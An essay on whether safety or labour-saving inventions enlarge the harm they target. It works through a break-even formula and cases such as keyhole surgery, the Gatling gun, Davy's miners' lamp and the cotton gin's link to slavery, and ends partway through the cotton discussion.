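# Technologies that enlarged the harm they were meant to reduce

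## How a remedy can enlarge its own harm, and how to tell

From 1989 onward, American surgeons adopted laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery for removing diseased gallbladders, working through a few small cuts with a camera and thin instruments instead of opening the abdomen with one long cut. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) reports that, across all 54 acute care hospitals in the state, the share of gallbladder operations that ended in the patient's death fell by a third, from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. But the yearly number of operations per thousand residents, adjusted for age, rose 28 per cent, from 1.69 in the late 1980s to 2.17 in 1992, and the total number of deaths from gallbladder surgery did not change significantly.

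A remedy is an invention or technique that lowers the harm from each use of something, such as each operation, each mile on the road or each ton of coal. Because each use is now safer or cheaper, people do more of it, or do it in places they used to avoid. Engineers, doctors and economists have all encountered this pattern. Usually the extra use cancels part of the gain. Sometimes, the claim goes, it outweighs the gain, leaving more total harm than if nobody had invented the remedy. Energy economists call this backfire, and the word applies equally well to injuries and deaths. People have made this claim about the safety lamp that Humphry Davy built for coal miners in 1815, filtered cigarettes and many other inventions, but it is much better supported in some cases than in others.

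### The break-even rule

A short formula keeps the bookkeeping straight:

Total harm = activity × harm rate × severity

Total harm is activity times harm rate times severity. Activity is how much of the harmful thing people do, the harm rate is the chance of harm each time they do it, and severity is how bad the harm is when it happens. Researchers on drugs and tobacco use nearly the same formula. "Principles of Harm Reduction", a chapter of an American report on making tobacco less dangerous (National Academies Press), defines total harm as the harmfulness of each use, times each user's intensity of use, times the number of users. The product of the last two is activity.

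The formula is true by definition, but it is useful because a change in one factor can change another. The same chapter lists three ways in which making a habit less harmful may spread it: people who would have avoided it start, people who would have quit continue, and people who had quit return to it. These choices depend on how dangerous people believe the habit to be, and those beliefs may be wrong.

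Suppose a remedy lowers the harm rate by a fraction *f* and leaves severity alone. Each unit of activity now does only (1 − *f*) times the harm it did before. If activity grows to *k* times what it would have been, the new total is *k* × (1 − *f*) times the old one, and that is an increase only when

*k* > 1 / (1 − *f*)

Suppose a remedy cuts the harm from each use by 60 per cent. Each use then does 40 per cent of its former harm, so total harm returns to its original level when use reaches 2.5 times what it was (1 / 0.4). Total harm is a fifth lower than before if use doubles and a fifth higher if it triples.

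| Cut in the harm rate | Growth in activity that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The threshold rises steeply with *f*. Activity must expand enormously to cancel a remedy that nearly eliminates a harm, but a small increase can cancel a weak remedy that people trust. If a remedy only reassures people, *f* is zero and any increase in activity makes it backfire.

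In Maryland *f* was one third, which puts the threshold at 1.5, and operations grew by a factor of 1.28. That works out to roughly 14 deaths a year per million residents before and 12 after, a difference that is hard to tell from chance in a single state. So keyhole surgery did not backfire there, but it prevented far fewer deaths than the fall in deaths per operation would suggest. These figures leave out any good the extra operations did. Keyhole patients also tended to be younger than those who had the older operation, and fewer of them had an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so part of the one-third fall probably came from operating on people who were unlikely to die anyway. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers still put the odds of death with keyhole surgery at about a fifth of those with open surgery. But any remedy that draws in easy cases will lower the average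 harm rate, even if nobody who was already at risk is any safer.

Whether a remedy backfires depends on which burden one counts. The same operation did backfire when measured in money. Quebec's health technology assessors, the Conseil d'Evaluation des Technologies (1995), found that each keyhole operation cost less than an open one, but that the growing number of operations raised the direct cost to the province's health system by 16.3 per cent, or about $8 million.

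A remedy can also change how severe each harm is. If it multiplies severity by a factor *g*, the threshold becomes 1 / (*g* × (1 − *f*)). With the earlier 60 per cent cut and harms that are twice as severe, activity has to grow by only a quarter to cancel the gain. This matters for any protection that prevents many small failures but not the rare large one.

### Four tests for an alleged case

Harm that rises after an invention is weak evidence that the invention backfired. Four questions help to sort the cases:

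1. Was the remedy aimed at this harm, either because its inventor meant to reduce it or because the people who adopted the remedy expected that it would?
2. Is the harm that grew the same harm?
3. Did the total grow, or only the number of incidents that people notice?
4. Did the remedy cause the growth, so that total harm ended up above what it would have been without the remedy?

Refrigerators show why the second question is needed. Early ones used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley and colleagues working for General Motors introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did not burn and were far less toxic. Decades later chemists discovered that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. That was a grave new harm, but CFCs did not increase the harm they were meant to reduce, poisonings from leaking refrigerators.

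The cobra bounty is a different kind of failure. As the story goes, British officials in colonial Delhi paid for dead cobras, and townspeople bred cobras to collect the money, then released them when the payments stopped. There is little good evidence that this happened. Even if it did, the bounty did not make encounters with cobras any safer. It paid for dead cobras as a sign of success, and people could supply them without reducing the number in the wild. A better-designed reward would have fixed the problem.

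On the third question, newspapers report an accident that kills fifty people but not fifty accidents that kill one person each. Officials also tend to keep better records as an industry grows, so recorded injuries may rise while the actual number falls.

The fourth question causes the most trouble. A rise in total harm doesn't prove that a remedy backfired. Suppose an industry adopts a remedy that cuts the harm rate by 60 per cent, then triples its output over twenty years. Total harm rises by a fifth (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). But if demand would have doubled output anyway, harm would have doubled without the remedy, so the remedy prevented two fifths of it. Conversely, if the industry was about to close its most dangerous sites and the remedy kept them open, total harm might fall year after year and still be higher than it would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without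 the remedy (the counterfactual), so historians have to estimate it, for instance from places that adopted the remedy late or not at all.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described two of these difficulties in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). One is deciding how far a consequence follows from an action. The other is knowing what people originally intended, since they revise their account of it afterwards. Merton's example was a rider thrown from a horse who said he was "simply dismounting".

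Merton also gave five reasons why actions go wrong. People may have no way of knowing the consequences, or they may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider anything beyond it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act on a basic value that rules out weighing the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. For remedies, the focus on the immediate result seems the most important of these reasons. An inventor watches the harm rate, because that is what the invention changes, and leaves it to others to consider how much people will use it. Merton added that unanticipated consequences can be welcome. A backfire can also be anticipated, since a manufacturer may know that a safer product will sell more.

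### The Gatling gun

The Gatling gun is a favourite example of a humane invention gone wrong, and it does badly on these tests.

Richard Gatling, an inventor with a medical degree, patented a hand-cranked gun with six revolving barrels in November 1862, during the American Civil War. He explained the idea to a friend in an 1877 letter, which HistoryNet quoted in 2010. He had watched troops leave Indianapolis and had seen the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead had been killed by sickness and exposure rather than by the enemy. He reasoned that a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for big armies and so spare most of those men. In terms of the formula, Gatling wanted to reduce the activity, the number of soldiers in the field, by making each soldier far deadlier.

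The letter was written some fifteen years after the patent, which weakens it as evidence. Most of what survives from the war years is sales material. An 1863 brochure promised that no troops would stand against such a gun, which is a humanitarian argument of a kind, since an enemy who gives up at once does not die. In February 1864, hoping for an order from President Lincoln, Gatling recommended the gun as "just the thing needed to aid in crushing the present rebellion", words that Jerry Morelock quotes in a 2019 article for HistoryNet. The American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991) adds that a friend, the future president Benjamin Harrison, had encouraged Gatling to turn to weapons. The letter could still be sincere, because people can want to save lives and sell guns at the same time, but it is weak evidence that Gatling's motive was purely humanitarian.

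It is harder still to establish whether the gun enlarged war. It played little part in the Civil War. National Archives' *The Gatling Gun Patent Drawing* reports that General Benjamin Butler used it at the siege of Petersburg in 1864–65, but Morelock finds no verifiable proof that it was ever used in combat in that war, and suggests that soldiers confused it with a rival, the Agar "coffee mill" gun. The US Army adopted it only in 1866. Armies then used it around the world, often against people with much weaker weapons. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) describes a single Gatling killing 473 Zulus within minutes in 1879. That figure is horrifying, but one visible incident cannot stand in for a total. To show that the gun increased the harm, a historian would have to compare the deaths in those wars with the deaths if the same armies had used rifles and field guns instead,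 and the popular accounts do not attempt this.

The First World War does not show that Gatling's gun enlarged the harm it was meant to reduce. American Heritage repeats a claim that machine guns caused 92 per cent of that war's casualties, but historians usually attribute the majority to artillery. The machine guns of 1914 also worked on a different principle, introduced by Hiram Maxim in 1884, in which the recoil of each shot loads and fires the next. Agar's gun had come before Gatling's, and the French were developing a rapid-firing gun of their own, so such weapons would very likely have appeared at about the same time without Gatling. The armies of 1914 were enormous, so his hope that the gun would reduce the size of armies failed, but that failure alone does not mean the gun increased the harm.

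### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, drew the same distinction between a measure that achieves nothing and one that achieves the opposite of its aim. He sorted the usual objections to reform into three kinds. The futility thesis holds that a reform will change nothing that matters, the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier gain, and the perversity thesis that it will worsen what it was meant to improve. The perversity thesis is the claim of backfire, and Hirschman traced it, in wording that hardly changed, through two centuries of polemic against the French Revolution, then universal suffrage, then the welfare state. In 1833 the essayist Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the English Poor Laws, which gave relief to the destitute, "the arch-creator of distress". In 1984 the political scientist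 Charles Murray made the same charge against American welfare programmes. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds these objections on the left as well as the right.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but thought them much rarer than people claim, and most of his reasons apply to inventions as well as laws. Side effects usually cancel only part of a benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, he wrote, but the carelessness is quite unlikely to kill more people than the belts save. Other measures prompt almost no change in behavior. Hardly anyone, for example, will blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Policymakers also act repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse result.

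Hirschman had also checked one such legend against the historical record. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, from conservatives and radicals alike, it had only prompted landowners to evict their tenants. Hirschman came away certain that the critics had been unfair to the law, which had produced several useful results.

Hirschman's argument from correction carries over least well to technology. It works only if the harm appears soon and where the people who can change course will see it. A disease that takes thirty years to develop gives no such warning, and neither does a flood that comes once in a century. An invention is also harder to change than a statute once millions of people own one. Besides, an argument's long history has no bearing on whether it is true in a particular case. Critics of a safety device could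 be right even if critics of the Poor Laws were wrong about relief. Hirschman's history does justify suspicion of anyone who asserts a backfire without estimating how much activity grew.

### Why collections of ironic cases mislead

Writers have no story to tell about a remedy that works without odd consequences, so they tend to leave it out. Hirschman complained that observers neglect these cases, along with side effects that turn out to be welcome. A reader who has met a dozen stories of safety devices that killed people may well conclude, on poor evidence, that safety devices often do.

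Selective retelling can make backfire look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 remedies backfired. Writers retell all 20, because they make good stories, but only about ten of the other 980. Someone who reads all their books meets about 30 remedies and sees two thirds of them backfire, when the true share is 2 per cent. A reader can still learn a good deal from these books about how remedies backfire, but can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

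As these stories are retold, the inventors' motives also come to seem purer and other causes drop out, as happened with Gatling. Many popular examples come from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when population and output were growing so fast that the total of almost anything went up after almost any invention.

It is better to look at cases collected for another purpose. The National Academies Press chapter compares eight measures for what they might teach about tobacco, and warns that some of its entries are conjecture. It records or expects more of the risky behaviour for three of the eight: light and filter cigarettes, tobacco products with some of the poisons removed, and compulsory seat belts, where the risky behaviour is fast driving. Yet it concludes that car safety measures reduced deaths and injuries on balance. The research it reviews found no credible sign that needle exchanges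 increase drug use among the people who attend them. Condom programmes in schools did not noticeably increase sexual activity, though they did little measurable good either. Outside the eight, the chapter also mentions a Scottish scheme to serve drinks in glasses that crumble instead of shattering, so that pub fights would do less damage. It is hard to see why that would make anyone fight more. In these cases, people respond to remedies fairly often, but the chapter treats a response large enough to cancel the whole benefit as a serious danger only for the tobacco products.

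## Miners' safety lamps and the opening of gassy seams

In the early nineteenth century, coal owners in north-east England left a great deal of good coal in the ground because gas made it too dangerous to mine by candlelight. After the safety lamp was invented in 1815, owners sent men to mine this coal, in some of the most dangerous places in the coalfield. The men ran less risk there with lamps than they would have with candles, but without the lamp many of them would not have been sent there.

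### Firedamp and the wire gauze

The gas that miners called firedamp is mainly methane. It seeps out of the coal and can explode when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air. According to Edwards's article *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, written for the Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford, tallow candles set off most of the explosions. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a Victorian history, quotes an 1813 estimate by John Buddle, the region's leading "viewer", or colliery manager, that burning caused only a quarter of the deaths. He thought the other victims suffocated in afterdamp, the mixture of gases that an explosion leaves behind.

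On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys in a deeper seam that the owners had added to the pit in 1810. John Hodgson, the clergyman who buried most of the dead, helped found a society in Sunderland to prevent such accidents. In 1815 the society turned to Humphry Davy, the most celebrated chemist in Britain.

Thomas (2015), in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, describes the experiments that followed. Davy found that firedamp needs more heat to ignite than other flammable gases, and that a flame will not travel down a narrow enough tube. A flame in a mixture of coal gas and air took one second to travel a foot through a tube a quarter of an inch wide, but he could not make the mixture explode in a tube a seventh of an inch wide. Metal tubes stopped flames better than glass ones, he thought because metal draws off heat faster.

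Wire gauze works like a sheet of very short metal tubes. Firedamp enters the lamp and burns inside the gauze, but the burning gas loses so much heat to the wire on its way out that it cannot ignite the gas outside. The coarsest gauze Davy tried, with 625 holes to the square inch, proved safe. Buddle took one of the first lamps into a mine, saw the gauze glow red-hot without causing an explosion, and told the men around him that they had "at last subdued this monster".

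George Stephenson, a colliery engineer who later became famous for his railways, had meanwhile built his own lamp, with a glass cylinder that took in air through small holes. He tested it underground in October 1815. His supporters and Humphry Davy's quarrelled for years over who had come first. Neither man patented his lamp.

Davy warned that a current of air faster than six or seven feet per second could blow the lamp's flame against the gauze and heat it until the gas outside caught fire. The gauze also rusted in wet pits. The mining engineer Robert Galloway reports in *Annals of Coal Mining and the Coal Trade* (1898) that the lamp gave only about a quarter of the light of a candle, so some miners unscrewed the top to see better. Buddle said in 1829 that hardly a month passed without a punishment for mishandling a lamp, and magistrates sent some offenders to prison. Most mining accidents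 were falls of rock or coal, and The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* argues that a man working in dim light was more likely to be caught by one.

### The coal that candles could not reach

Miners in the north-east cut coal in a grid of passages and left thick pillars of it to hold up the roof. They could remove the pillars later, but the roof then came down and gas collected in the hollow, known as the goaf. Before the lamp, the only alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, a hand-cranked wheel that threw sparks off a flint. It gave very little light, tired the people who turned it, and could itself set off an explosion. Owners of gassy mines therefore left many pillars in place.

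The lamp soon allowed owners to reopen abandoned workings. Galloway, in *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (1882), reports that the owners of Walker colliery, on the Tyne, abandoned it in 1811 and reopened it in 1818 with the help of Davy's lamp. It was still producing coal more than sixty years later. Owners also recovered abandoned workings at Wallsend, Hebburn, Jarrow and several other pits. The effect extended beyond the north-east to the Oldham district of Lancashire, where colliers received a booklet, *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility of the Davy Safety Lamp*, which described firedamp as having been "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many of the local pits.

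The industry had expected all of this. In June 1816, five months after the first underground trial, Buddle wrote to thank Davy for "an invention calculated to prolong our supply of mineral coal".

Thirteen years later a committee of the House of Lords asked Buddle whether the lamp had much reduced accidents from explosions. He thought it had, but said the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, for a little under half of which the mines had had the lamp. The transcript, *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, also records his explanation that owners were working far more dangerous mines, which "could not now have been in existence at all" without the lamp.

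Buddle is a good witness on this point because he had championed the lamp from the start and had every reason to report that it had reduced deaths. Later writers exaggerated his evidence. *Coal Mines Inspection*, for example, claims he told the Lords that more people had died since the lamp was introduced than in a similar period before it.

### Did more miners die?

In 1835 a select committee of the House of Commons reported that deaths had risen by a fifth, from 447 in the eighteen years before the lamp to 538 in the eighteen years after. According to Galloway's *Annals*, this result particularly struck the committee's members. The summary in *Coal Mines Inspection* says they attributed the rise to "the larger out-put of coal", the more extensive workings that accompanied it, and "the opening of fresh and more fiery seams". The opening of fiery seams suggests that the lamp contributed to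 the rise, but output could have grown without the lamp.

The count of deaths is weak. The committee admitted that it had "failed in obtaining accurate information as to the number of lives lost", and many counties had sent no figures. Record-keeping also improved at almost the same time as the lamp appeared. Colliery owners had long stifled inquiry into deaths underground, and coroners seldom held inquests on the victims. Inquests became frequent after the Sunderland society complained to the magistrates and a judge took up the matter at Newcastle in 1814. If the earlier record missed just five more deaths a year than the later one, better recording would explain the whole increase.

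A local writer, John Sykes, made another count from newspaper reports of miners killed in the north-east, which Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century* reproduces:

| Years | Deaths reported | Compared with the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1784 | 47 | |
| 1785–1799 | 170 | 3.6 times |
| 1800–1814 | 323 | 1.9 times |
| 1815–1829 | 587 | 1.8 times |

The last row is less damning than it looks, because reported deaths had been rising at least as fast before anyone had a safety lamp. The row also covers every kind of accident. In 1815, before the lamp was in use, water burst into Heaton colliery and killed between 75 and about 90 people, according to differing accounts in the Northern Mines Research Society's *Heaton Colliery Inrush Newcastle on Tyne 1815*. Without Heaton, the figure for 1815 to 1829 is about 500, still more than 50% higher than in the period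 before. But newspapers missed many deaths, especially when only one man died, and owners sometimes persuaded editors not to report them.

Deaths among miners probably did not fall in the twenty years after the safety lamp was introduced, and they may well have risen, though nobody can say by how much.

### Fewer deaths for each ton

The same years look much better when deaths are measured against coal output. In the lecture *Safety Underground*, the historian of science James (2015) reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, apart from a jump in 1844.

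Total deaths can rise while deaths per ton fall, as long as output grows fast enough. If deaths rose by a fifth while output rose by half, deaths per ton fell by a fifth. If output doubled instead, deaths per ton fell by two fifths. A steeper fall would require faster growth in output, unless the death counts are wrong. If some deaths in the early years went unrecorded, deaths per ton fell even more than the records show. Some of the recorded fall may also be due to timing, because the Felling explosion and the Heaton flood both happened shortly before the lamp was introduced, and a lamp could not have prevented the flood.

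Opening gassy seams can raise total deaths even when the lamp makes every seam safer. Suppose that, with candles, mining a million tons kills four miners in ordinary seams and sixteen in gassy ones, so owners mine a million tons a year from the ordinary seams and leave the gassy ones alone. A lamp then cuts both figures by three quarters, to one and four. Owners keep mining a million tons a year from the ordinary seams and add another million from the gassy ones. Annual deaths rise from four to five, although deaths per million tons fall from 4 to 2.5.

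Deaths per ton are also a poor measure of the danger to an individual miner. If better haulage lets each man produce twice as much coal, deaths per ton can halve while his chance of being killed stays the same.

### Candles, gunpowder and stale air

Some contemporaries blamed the lamp itself. The most vocal were Upton and Roberts, London manufacturers who sold a rival lamp. They showed Staffordshire mine owners that a fast stream of gas could push a flame through Davy's gauze, and when the 1835 committee tested nine designs in a laboratory, only the Upton and Roberts lamp passed. But the laboratory jets were stronger than the air currents in most working places. Buddle had between 1,000 and 1,500 Davy lamps in use every day and said that, to his knowledge, none had caused an explosion in nearly twenty years. The Upton and Roberts lamp went out so easily that five years after the test no northern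 mine had adopted it.

Most of the great explosions, including those at Wallsend, Jarrow and Willington, happened where miners were still using candles. Galloway shows that most British coalfields used the lamp only occasionally for about twenty years after 1815. In the north-east, men carried it when they removed pillars, but the men who cut the first passages kept their candles. The coal in these passages was often so hard that they had to blast it loose with gunpowder, a practice that spread at about the same time as the lamp. Since gunpowder ignites firedamp anyway, managers saw little point in giving up candles, which gave better light. Some also believed that candles kept the men alert and that lamps made them careless. In 1844, after an explosion killed 95 people at Haswell colliery, the physicist Michael Faraday went down to investigate and found that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder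 while a naked candle burned.

This seems to clear the lamp of only part of the blame. Removing pillars left large hollows full of gas. In one of the Wallsend pits, Buddle left them open to the passages that carried stale air away, and relied on keeping naked lights at a distance. People later suspected that this arrangement had caused the Wallsend explosion of 1835, which killed 102. If they were right, the lamp helped create the conditions for a disaster in a part of the mine where nobody was using it.

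Critics mainly blamed bad ventilation. After another explosion, in 1839, a committee of citizens in South Shields spent three years investigating mine accidents. The magazine review *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines* (1843) quotes their conclusion that owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and had comparatively neglected ventilation. In one colliery, a single shaft less than fourteen feet across supplied air to at least seventy miles of passages. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the House of Lords discussed the committee's findings in 1849, including the claim that even the best lamps increased the danger in some conditions. That year The Spectator called the safety lamp "a fatal gift", because it allowed owners to send men into air that only the lamp's gauze kept from exploding. The Marxist historian A. L. Morton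 wrote in 1938 that the lamp had often served as an excuse for not ventilating a mine properly.

Owners had a financial motive to rely on the lamp. By Buddle's figures a simple Davy lamp cost five or six shillings, while sinking and equipping a new pit could cost more than £30,000. But the air in northern mines was already bad before the lamp existed. In 1813 Buddle was satisfied with a current of no more than 7,200 cubic feet a minute, and he wrote that more machinery for moving air would do nothing to prevent explosions. Even with the lamp available, collieries on the river Wear improved their ventilation from the early 1820s by widening their airways and building larger furnaces, whose rising heat drew air through the mine. By 1835 Hetton colliery was moving 96,300 cubic feet a minute, while the whole of Wallsend got about 5,000. The lamp probably let some owners put off improvements,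 but it is hard to believe that all of them would have ventilated their mines properly without it.

Edwards also points out that miners had to buy their own lamps. At the lowest wage Buddle mentioned, fourteen shillings a week, a lamp cost more than a third of a week's pay. The expense helps explain why the lamp did less good than Davy had hoped, but it cannot explain an increase in harm, since a miner who kept using a candle because he could not afford a lamp was no worse off than if nobody had invented one.

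### How strong is the case for backfire?

The lamp is a better candidate for a technology that backfired than the Gatling gun, because Davy designed it to prevent deaths from firedamp, and firedamp explosions went on killing miners in large numbers. It is less certain whether total deaths rose, because the records are poor.

The lamp did cause some of the extra mining. Walker colliery had closed and then reopened, and Buddle was in a position to know why. But whether the lamp backfired across the whole coalfield depends on what the owners would have done without it. Felling shows that they were already opening deeper, gassier seams by candlelight. If they had kept doing so, deaths might have continued to climb as they had since the 1770s, and the lamp may have saved many lives even though the total never fell. If they had instead closed one exhausted pit after another, as they had closed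 Walker, the lamp kept men in danger who would otherwise have left it. Even then, some of those men would have found work in other mines, because demand for coal was growing.

The lamp therefore quite likely did more harm than good at particular reopened pits, but this is unproven for the industry as a whole. There is much better evidence that in its first twenty years the lamp saved far fewer lives than its performance in a single gassy passage would suggest, because owners used much of the added safety to reach more coal.

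### What brought the deaths down

The lasting improvement came later. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* (2015), compared Europe's main coal-producing countries. Over those fifty years British output more than quadrupled and European output grew sevenfold, yet a mine worker's yearly risk of dying in an accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent everywhere except Prussia. In Prussia it rose by two thirds up to 1870 and began to fall only in the 1880s. By the late 1890s the death rate from explosions was close to zero in every country they studied.

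Murray and Silvestre give most of the credit to modest inventions that worked together. Steam-driven fans replaced furnaces and diluted the gas before it could reach an explosive level. By 1876 British mines had about 200 fans of the most successful type, designed by Théophile Guibal, who taught at a Belgian mining school. Stronger ventilation created a problem for the old lamps, which were designed for still air, yet three fifths of the safety lamps in British mines in 1868 were still Davy's. Belgian and French engineers developed lamps that stayed alight in a moving current, and chemists produced explosives that could break up coal without igniting firedamp.

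Other historians have given more weight to government mine inspectors in Britain and other countries. Murray and Silvestre reply that the timing does not fit, because serious inspection in Britain began only in 1872, when the overall death rate had already fallen by more than half, and the sharp drop in explosion deaths came about twenty years after that. Their statistical analysis, which covers France and Prussia, links installing fans to fewer explosion deaths. They also found that a stricter mining law in Prussia was associated with fewer deaths from collapsing roofs and walls, so inspection may have helped with dangers that inspectors could see. They had no comparable figures on lamps, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of better lamps from that of better ventilation.

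In 1885 accidents killed 169 French coal miners, 42 of them in firedamp explosions. By the turn of the century France had two thirds more miners and produced nearly twice as much coal. Deaths from firedamp had fallen by about three quarters, but the total number killed each year had hardly changed.

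## Labour-saving machines that created more labour

The slowest step in a process limits its output. A machine that speeds up that step saves labour there, but it can make it profitable to put more people to work on the other steps. The best-known example is the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Planters in the American South adopted it in the 1790s. The work that went into cotton then grew enormously, and enslaved people did most of it. Historians have made a similar argument about washing machines and vacuum cleaners, on weaker evidence.

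### Cleaning and picking

Suppose producing cotton takes only two steps, picking it and cleaning out the seeds. In a day, one worker can either pick enough to yield ten pounds of clean fibre or clean five pounds by hand. A planter with thirty workers produces the most fibre, 100 pounds a day, by having ten pick and twenty clean.

A machine then lets one worker clean 50 pounds a day. If the planter can sell only 100 pounds a day, ten pickers and two cleaners are enough, and the other eighteen workers have nothing to do. But if there are more fields to pick and more buyers, the planter can put twenty-five workers to picking and five to cleaning, and produce 250 pounds. Each worker now produces two and a half times as much cotton as before, so if the price holds, the planter has a strong reason to acquire more workers.

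The break-even rule for deaths also applies to labour. Here, labour per pound falls by 60 per cent, so total labour grows only if output rises above 2.5 times its old level, though field labour grows with any increase in output.

A machine that speeds up one step cannot save more labour than that step used. Workers also have to plant and hoe cotton, and if planting and hoeing take as long as cleaning by hand did, the same machine reduces the labour needed for each pound by only 36 per cent. Output then has to grow by a little over half for total labour to return to its earlier level.

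This requires cheap, plentiful land for the extra pickers to work, and buyers who will take the extra cotton without too steep a fall in price. In the two-step example, the price could fall by up to 60 per cent and each worker would still earn the planter at least as much as before. The American South met both conditions, with new land to plant and British cotton mills to buy the crop.

### What Whitney set out to do

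In 1793 Eli Whitney, a recent Yale graduate who had gone south to take a teaching post, was staying at Catherine Greene's plantation near Savannah, Georgia. In a letter to his father that September, he said Greene's guests had agreed that a machine to clean cotton quickly would be "a great thing both to the Country and to the inventor". He made a small model in about ten days, was soon offered a hundred guineas for the rights, and gave up the post to perfect the machine. He wrote that one man turning it by hand could clean ten times as much cotton as by any earlier method, that a man with a horse could do more than fifty men with the old machines, and that it would save all this labour "without throwing any class of People out of business".

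Whitney's aims were therefore to save labour and to make money. Popular accounts often add a humanitarian motive. Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney’s Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), published by the US National Archives, claims that he first thought the gin might end slavery, but it cites no source. Whitney did not mention slavery in the letter to his father. In another letter, to Thomas Jefferson, who handled patents as Secretary of State, he gave fifty pounds of cleaned cotton as the set daily task of one enslaved worker. This passage, reprinted in History Weblog's *struggle to patent the cotton gin* (2020), suggests that he assumed enslaved people would work the machine. There is even less evidence for a humanitarian motive in Whitney's case than in Gatling's, since Gatling claimed one in writing.

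### The gins that came before

Cotton gins existed long before Whitney invented a new kind. For centuries people in India and China had cleaned cotton by squeezing it between two rollers set too close together for the seeds to pass. American planters used roller gins on long-staple cotton, which grows only near the coast and has smooth seeds that come away easily. Short-staple cotton grows across much more of the South, but its fuzzy seeds cling to the fibre. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Eli Whitney in Georgia* repeats the traditional account that workers had to pick these seeds out by hand.

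Whitney replaced the rollers with a turning cylinder set with wire teeth. The teeth dragged the fibre through slits too narrow for the seeds, and a rotating brush swept it off on the other side.

The historian Angela Lakwete disputed the traditional account in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003). In passages quoted in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, she writes that most planters were already cleaning short-staple cotton with foot-powered roller gins. In 1788 Joseph Eve had introduced a self-feeding roller gin powered by animals, wind or water, though it was expensive and temperamental. Whitney acknowledged earlier gins in his *Cotton gin petition* of 1793, where he promised that two people with his machine, driven by horses or water, would clean as much cotton as a hundred people using the gins then in common use.

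The legend that nobody could clean short-staple cotton efficiently before Whitney owes much to a lawsuit. According to Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, an essay that rejects the claim in its title, Whitney's business partner Phineas Miller argued in a patent case that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without the invention. Miller had a share in the patent and was trying to win sympathy for it, but the judge largely accepted his argument and repeated it in the decision.

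Whitney's cotton gin saved less labour compared with the foot-powered roller gin than compared with cleaning cotton by hand. Freedom Center's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* (2020) estimates that an enslaved worker could clean about five pounds a day by hand and fifty with Whitney's hand-powered gin. By the Civil War, steam-powered gins were producing about 2,500 pounds a day. Whitney's gin also tore the fibres, which made them harder to spin, and some planters were still using foot-powered gins in the 1860s.

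### Cotton and slavery, 1790 to 1860

American cotton output grew from between 2,000 and 9,000 bales in 1790, depending on the source, to more than four million bales of about 500 pounds each in 1860. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) reports that output grew sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860, while output per worker in cotton grew fourfold. If both figures are right, about fifteen times as many people were working in cotton in 1860 as in 1800.

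The census counted 697,624 enslaved people in 1790, 1,191,362 in 1810 and nearly four million in 1860. These figures alone cannot establish that the cotton gin caused the growth, though writers often present it as the cause. The enslaved population grew by about 2.5 per cent a year over the period, and slightly faster before 1810 than after. Most of the growth came from births, since Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. Without the gin these children would still have been born into slavery, unless the southern states had begun to abolish it.

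Cotton clearly changed where enslaved people lived and what work they did, but its effect on their number is much less clear. The Freedom Center estimates that slaveholders sold about one million people from northern states and the upper South to the lower South, where planters wanted them to grow cotton. These sales broke up many families. Tobacco planters in the older states, whose crop was in less demand, could get high prices for the people they owned. In northern states that were gradually abolishing slavery, some owners sold people south before the law could free them. Kidnappers also seized free Black people in the North and sold them to plantations.

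Most of the work on the new plantations was in the fields. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an essay for history teachers, explains that cotton suited slavery because one overseer could watch and punish dozens of people working in a gang. During the harvest they worked from sunrise to sunset, and into the night when the moon was full. The gin had spared some of them the painful job of picking out seeds, but its introduction was, according to the essay, a disaster for enslaved people as a whole.

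Once cleaning was fast, picking limited how much a plantation could produce. According to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*, workers picked around 200 pounds of raw cotton a day and faced violence if they missed their quotas. In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) used the records of 142 plantations to show that the average amount each person picked per day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, which they credit mainly to new varieties of cotton. The historian Edward Baptist attributes almost all of the increase to violence, according to a San Francisco University High School page summarising his 2014 book. Better seed seems the more likely explanation for most of the rise, because planters were already whipping people in 1801. Even though picking had become several times faster, the demand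 for pickers was still growing.

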